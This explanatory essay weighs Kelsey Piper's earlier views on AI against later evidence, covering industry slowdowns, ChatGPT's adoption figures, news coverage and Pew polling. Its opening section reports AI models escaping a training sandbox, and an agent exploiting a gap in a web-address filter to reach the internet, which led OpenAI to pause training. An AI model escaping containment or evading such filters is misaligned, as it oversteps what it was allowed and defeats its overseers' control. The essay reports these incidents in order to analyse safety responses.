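OpenAI has since given Piper's belief something close to a test. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some of its training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

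A second incident followed on 20 September. OpenAI was training an agent on a search task, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The agent found a gap in the web address filter and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

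The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can now cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before resuming, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models' findings, listed in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, include escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

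So they did stop more than once, in a market at least as competitive as the one Piper described. They did so even though Anthropic had said days before the August announcement that its safeguards were strong enough for it to carry on. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that both companies were heading for stock market listings, which is a strong reason not to fall behind. This is evidence for Piper's view of researchers and against the bleakest version of her view of competition.

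But the September pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI knew what had gone wrong and how to fix it. She feared a harder case, in which the warning sign has no known fix and stopping might mean giving up the lead. The evidence about that case is less encouraging. Also in September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed. He put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, Axios reported, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios described the companies as going "full speed ahead" anyway.

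Those researchers worried mostly about future systems, so they had not necessarily seen the signs that Piper thought would make them stop. Their statements are harder to reconcile with LeCun's remark. People at a leading company say that what they are building may be extremely dangerous, and they are building it anyway, many because they think someone less careful would otherwise build it.

### Slowing down, and who would be in charge

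If competition keeps companies building AI, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. Piper already wanted this in January 2023, when she wrote that she wished for a "slow, sleepy year" in AI, though she forecast a busy one in the same article.

In March, the week after GPT-4's release, Piper discussed slowing AI down on *Freaked Out?*, an episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show. She and Klein talked about whether AI needs coherent goals to be dangerous, what oversight could slow it down, and how competition with China affected the choices. They also asked whether the first disasters would be small enough to learn from, as Alexander had hoped in December. Piper was more optimistic than she had been the year before that regulators could be "on the ball". She recommended Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, among other books. In February she had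 mentioned the bomb as a product of wartime competition.

By 2026 some of the companies were asking for a slowdown. Altman told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement could be difficult, as Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI also says it will press for common international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

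Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan (2023) worried about proposals like this in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They were responding to a public statement that many AI leaders had signed that May, not to Piper, but their argument applies to hers. They argued that the greatest dangers of technology have historically come from the people who control it and use it to gain wealth and power. They thought a "rogue human" with AI's help could do terrible damage long before a rogue AI could, and that regulation designed around a rogue AI might make things worse by strengthening the companies that had asked to be regulated. They also said that if the signatories truly thought their systems might soon kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres.

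Part of this is compatible with what Piper wrote. Her February article was about companies and governments whose incentives might lead them to release unsafe systems, so she too was worried about the people in charge. Altman's cybersecurity warning was also about what humans might do with AI. Lazar and colleagues differed from Piper on priorities. They believed that a runaway AI was some way off and would take a scientific advance nobody could predict, so more immediate harms should come first.

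The best reply is that a distant danger may still need early work, because nobody knows how long alignment will take to solve. The case for treating it as distant has also weakened since 2023, because OpenAI has had to stop training runs after its models escaped containment. The two problems also overlap. Alexander pointed out that people who want less racist chatbots and people who fear extinction both need companies to be able to control their models, which companies currently can't do reliably.

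This reply does not address the point about power. A reliably controlled AI would be safer for everyone in one respect, but it would also give its owners more power. A slowdown negotiated among the leading companies could protect their lead, and Piper's case for going slower does not settle who should set the terms. Lazar and colleagues wanted the public to decide, and asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building such systems at all.

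## Did ChatGPT turn public attention to AI, as she wrote?

Piper thought ChatGPT had made the public notice AI, which people have to do before they can decide how far to take it. In *ChatGPT has given everyone a glimpse at AI's astounding progress*, she called ChatGPT "the general public's first hands-on introduction to how powerful modern AI has gotten". She wrote that many people were therefore having their own version of the "Gawdat moment".

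The name comes from Mo Gawdat's story about robotics researchers working on an AI that could pick up a ball. It failed many times, then grabbed the ball and held it up to them in an eerily human way. Gawdat said that the sight froze him and that "we're creating God". Piper wrote that many people who worked on AI had felt a similar mix of awe and dread in the previous few years, but that the public had rarely had the chance. Anyone could try GPT-3, but only on a relatively inaccessible site full of confusing settings. People could also chat with Meta's Blenderbot, but it was "really, really dumb". ChatGPT was capable and easy to use, and several people who used to be sceptical about AI had told her, "This is big."

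In January she claimed more broadly that 2022 had taken AI "from a niche subject to a mainstream one", and she gave image generators part of the credit. This is slightly at odds with her December claim. People had been typing descriptions into DALL-E 2 and Midjourney since the summer, so ChatGPT was not everyone's first hands-on experience of powerful AI, though it was the first for most people who wanted an AI they could talk to.

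Others also saw a turning point. Roose made the same argument about access in his column, which the NZ Herald carried. He wrote that a capable language model might be familiar to researchers, but that the public had never had such a powerful tool on a free, simple web page. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, called ChatGPT "one of those rare moments in technology" on 3 December, according to Gizmodo's *The world learns robots can write poems*. One newsletter, Old Goats' *Wonder and Dread*, had nearly the same pair of feelings in its title.

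The doubters mostly questioned how good the chatbot was. That December, the New York Times newsletter *ChatGPT is Social Media's Newest Star* pointed readers to an Atlantic article by Ian Bogost, who argued that ChatGPT was not as smart as people thought. Three years later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* that it had not lived up to expectations and that language models were not the way to AGI. Neither objection is evidence against Piper's claim about attention, because a flawed product can still attract it.

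### How many people tried it

According to Fortune (2022), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said more than a million people signed up in the first five days. The better-known figure of 100 million monthly users in January 2023 came from the bank UBS, which used traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023).

ChatGPT's growth was not a record. Rick Korzekwa (2023) checked these claims for AI Impacts in *How popular is ChatGPT?* and found that Pokémon GO had reached 100 million downloads in 27 days, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million users. The UBS analyst had said only that the bank could not remember an app growing at such a pace. Piper also got this wrong, in a Planned Obsolescence post she helped draft that calls the 100 million "record-breaking". Korzekwa still thought ChatGPT's growth was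 exceptional. Pokémon GO had months of publicity before its release, while he found no news articles that mentioned ChatGPT before it came out.

The figure of 100 million users may also be too high. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) trusted a New York Times report of over 30 million users after two months more. The newspaper's figure came from two people who knew the numbers, whereas Similarweb estimates traffic partly from browser extensions.

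Even 100 million people worldwide would have been a small part of the general public. In March 2023, 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT, but only 14% had used it, according to a Pew Research Center survey summarised in infoDOCKET's *A Majority of Americans Have Heard of ChatGPT* (2023). "Hands-on" therefore described about one American adult in seven. Most of the others who had heard of ChatGPT knew it from the news or from other people's conversations with it. Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* describes how screenshots of ChatGPT's work took over Twitter on the first weekend. Piper was still right that easy access mattered, because without it there would have been far fewer screenshots.

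Her description has become more accurate with time. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). CTV News gives 900 million for late February 2026. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly users in all.

### What happened to news coverage

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) has the most detailed count. The researchers collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the figure in the abstract is tenfold. The true increase may have been smaller, because the researchers found the articles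 through Google, which may favour recent pages. They also left out newspapers with paywalls, including the New York Times.

At most of the sites, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT. Some sites had barely covered AI before. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection date from the six months before the launch.

The increase began well before GPT-4. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counts 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023. Microsoft's new Bing probably added to the February total, but the number had already roughly doubled in January.

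But "niche" is too strong a word for AI before 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues write that coverage was already historically high before the launch, and they cite several studies that found a steep rise from about 2014. The Planned Obsolescence post more carefully describes *language models* as "a pretty niche scientific interest" in January 2022.

The same data partly support the credit Piper gave image generators. After ChatGPT's launch, sentences about AI used proportionally less language about pictures and other artworks, and more about texts. Ryazanov and colleagues think this is because image generators had already drawn coverage in the summer and autumn of 2022.

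### What the public noticed

Public awareness grew more slowly than news coverage. Pew has asked Americans several questions about AI repeatedly, and its latest rounds had 5,119 respondents in February 2026 and 3,488 in June. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, give the results for awareness and use, and Pew Research Center (2026) gives those for concern. Pew often asked the questions in different months of the same year:

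| Year | Had heard "a lot" about AI | Used ChatGPT | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (November) | – | – | 37% |
| 2022 (December) | 26% | – | 38% |
| 2023 | 33% | 18% | 52% |
| 2024 | 40% | 23% | 51% |
| 2025 | 47% | 34% | 50% |
| 2026 | 48% | 44% | 52% |

Pew changed the wording of the concern question after 2021 and of the other two in 2026, so small differences between those years mean little.

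Two weeks after the launch, when Piper's article was new, three-quarters of Americans had heard only a little about AI or nothing at all. There is no earlier figure for comparison, so the table can't show how much difference ChatGPT had already made. The share who had heard a lot rose by about seven points a year until 2025, which looks more like a technology spreading gradually than a sudden discovery. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* shows that share rising from a third to 62% among adults under 30 between 2022 and 2025, but by only 13 points, to 32%, among those aged 65 and over.

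Chatbots have also become what many people mean by AI. When Pew asked in February 2026 what kind of AI came to mind first, 29% of people mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Pew had never asked this before, but chatbots are very unlikely to have come first in 2021.

The survey results fit the emotional part of Piper's claim less well. In December 2022, 46% of Americans said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, roughly the mixture she described. But 45% had said the same in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. By August 2023 the figure had fallen to 36%, and most of the people who no longer gave that answer had become more concerned than excited. The share who were more excited than concerned also fell, from 15% to 10%.

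### Attention to AI risk

People can pay more attention to AI without thinking about catastrophe. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, and job losses were already among the main reasons for concern in 2021. Most of the new coverage was not about extinction either. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles, found that the number about short-term risks increased most from January 2023, while the number about long-term risks increased modestly. Most of the articles made no central argument about risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in 6.7% of North American news coverage of AI's risks, and risks to society in 50.9%.

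Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of articles with language about danger, such as warnings, threats or crime, rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's launch. This change was fairly small compared with the growth in total coverage. Applying the two percentages to the monthly averages gives about 50 such articles a month before the launch and 377 after it. Most of that increase would have happened even if the tone had stayed the same.

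They also read 200 sentences with such language from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from specific worries, such as fraud and cheating in exams. But vague threats from AI also rose, from about 15% of the sentences to about 30%. These could include the fears Piper wrote about, though a vague threat isn't necessarily a threat to humanity.

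The study cannot show how much of this was due to ChatGPT, because its second period covers all six months to the end of May 2023. Those months also included the Bing chatbot's strange behaviour, the release of GPT-4 and two open letters. In March, the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) recounts. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

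Monmouth University polled 805 American adults from 26 to 30 January 2023 (Kwak, *Only 1 in 10 Americans Say "AI Will Be Beneficial"*). Of these, 60% had heard of products like ChatGPT (Stein-Perlman 2023, *The public supports regulating AI for safety*). Monmouth also found that 55% were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015 (Monmouth University 2023).

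So more than half of Americans already had this worry before Bing's chatbot, GPT-4 or the letters. But ChatGPT may not be the reason. The two polls were eight years apart, and people who had followed AI news closely were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. If the launch had caused most of the increase, those who followed the news closely should have been more worried. Many people may have got the idea from films and agreed with it when a pollster asked.

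Pew's figures suggest that the following months mattered more for general unease. Concern was almost the same two weeks after the launch as it had been a year earlier, but had risen 14 points by the start of August 2023. That period includes both the spring's events and the months when most people first heard of ChatGPT, and no Pew survey in between separates their effects. The later rise among young people must have other causes. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows concern among adults under 30 rising from 42% in 2023 to 55% in June 2026. Over the same period, it fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64 and changed by no more than three points in the other age groups.

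By July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters had agreed with the extinction statement in a YouGov poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Agreeing with a pollster's statement takes little thought, so the poll is better evidence that the idea had become respectable than that voters were thinking about it much.

ChatGPT also contributed to the spring's events. Microsoft and Google were racing because of its success, and the March letter was a reaction to that race. By then the launch had also brought Piper's warnings to readers of the Times newsletter. Most likely, ChatGPT created a large audience for news about AI, and the events of the spring then made extinction part of that news. A review of the year in The Ringer (2023) describes the change of mood between January, when people were "making our little jokes" with ChatGPT, and December, when the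 pope called for a treaty to regulate AI.

ChatGPT may only have turned public attention to AI sooner. Willison pointed to the Times's report that OpenAI released it mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. If OpenAI had waited, a rival's chatbot might have had much the same effect a few months later.

### Progress that people stopped seeing

Three years later, Piper was worried that the public had stopped noticing AI's progress. In *AI predictions for 2026* (The Argument, 29 December), Piper (2025) wrote that most people could not name "a single thing that changed" in AI over the year, although the technology had "improved massively". She compared a version of Midjourney, the best image model widely available at the start of 2025, with Google's Nano Banana Pro, her choice for the best at the end. One of her test requests was for a photorealistic picture of four children crowded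 round a laptop on a couch, all in different and absurd postures.

She cited no survey for her remark about most people, but it is plausible. About half of American adults still did not use chatbots in February 2026, and 60% of them said a major reason was lack of interest.

The remark complicates what she wrote in 2022, when progress became visible because people could try the product themselves. In 2025 anyone could try Nano Banana Pro for free, and by her account most people still missed the change. The starting point explains part of the difference. ChatGPT's first users compared it with chatbots that could hardly hold a conversation, while a user in 2025 was comparing a good system with a better one, often on tasks the old one already did well enough.

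People also judge AI by the version they use. Ethan Mollick, quoted by Willison, said that almost everyone in his audiences had used the free version of ChatGPT and almost no one had used GPT-4. He thought that giving away the "bad" AI kept most people from seeing why a minority found the technology so important. An easy product can draw people in, as Piper said, but still leave them with an outdated idea of what AI can do.

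Piper had suggested another reason earlier that month in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (2025). She argued that people who dislike AI tend to assume it must be incompetent or useless, although whether it is good for the world and whether it works are separate questions. She called the dislike reasonable. Half of Americans had told Pew that June that they were more concerned than excited about AI. If Piper was right, their concern may have made it harder for many of them to see how quickly AI was improving.
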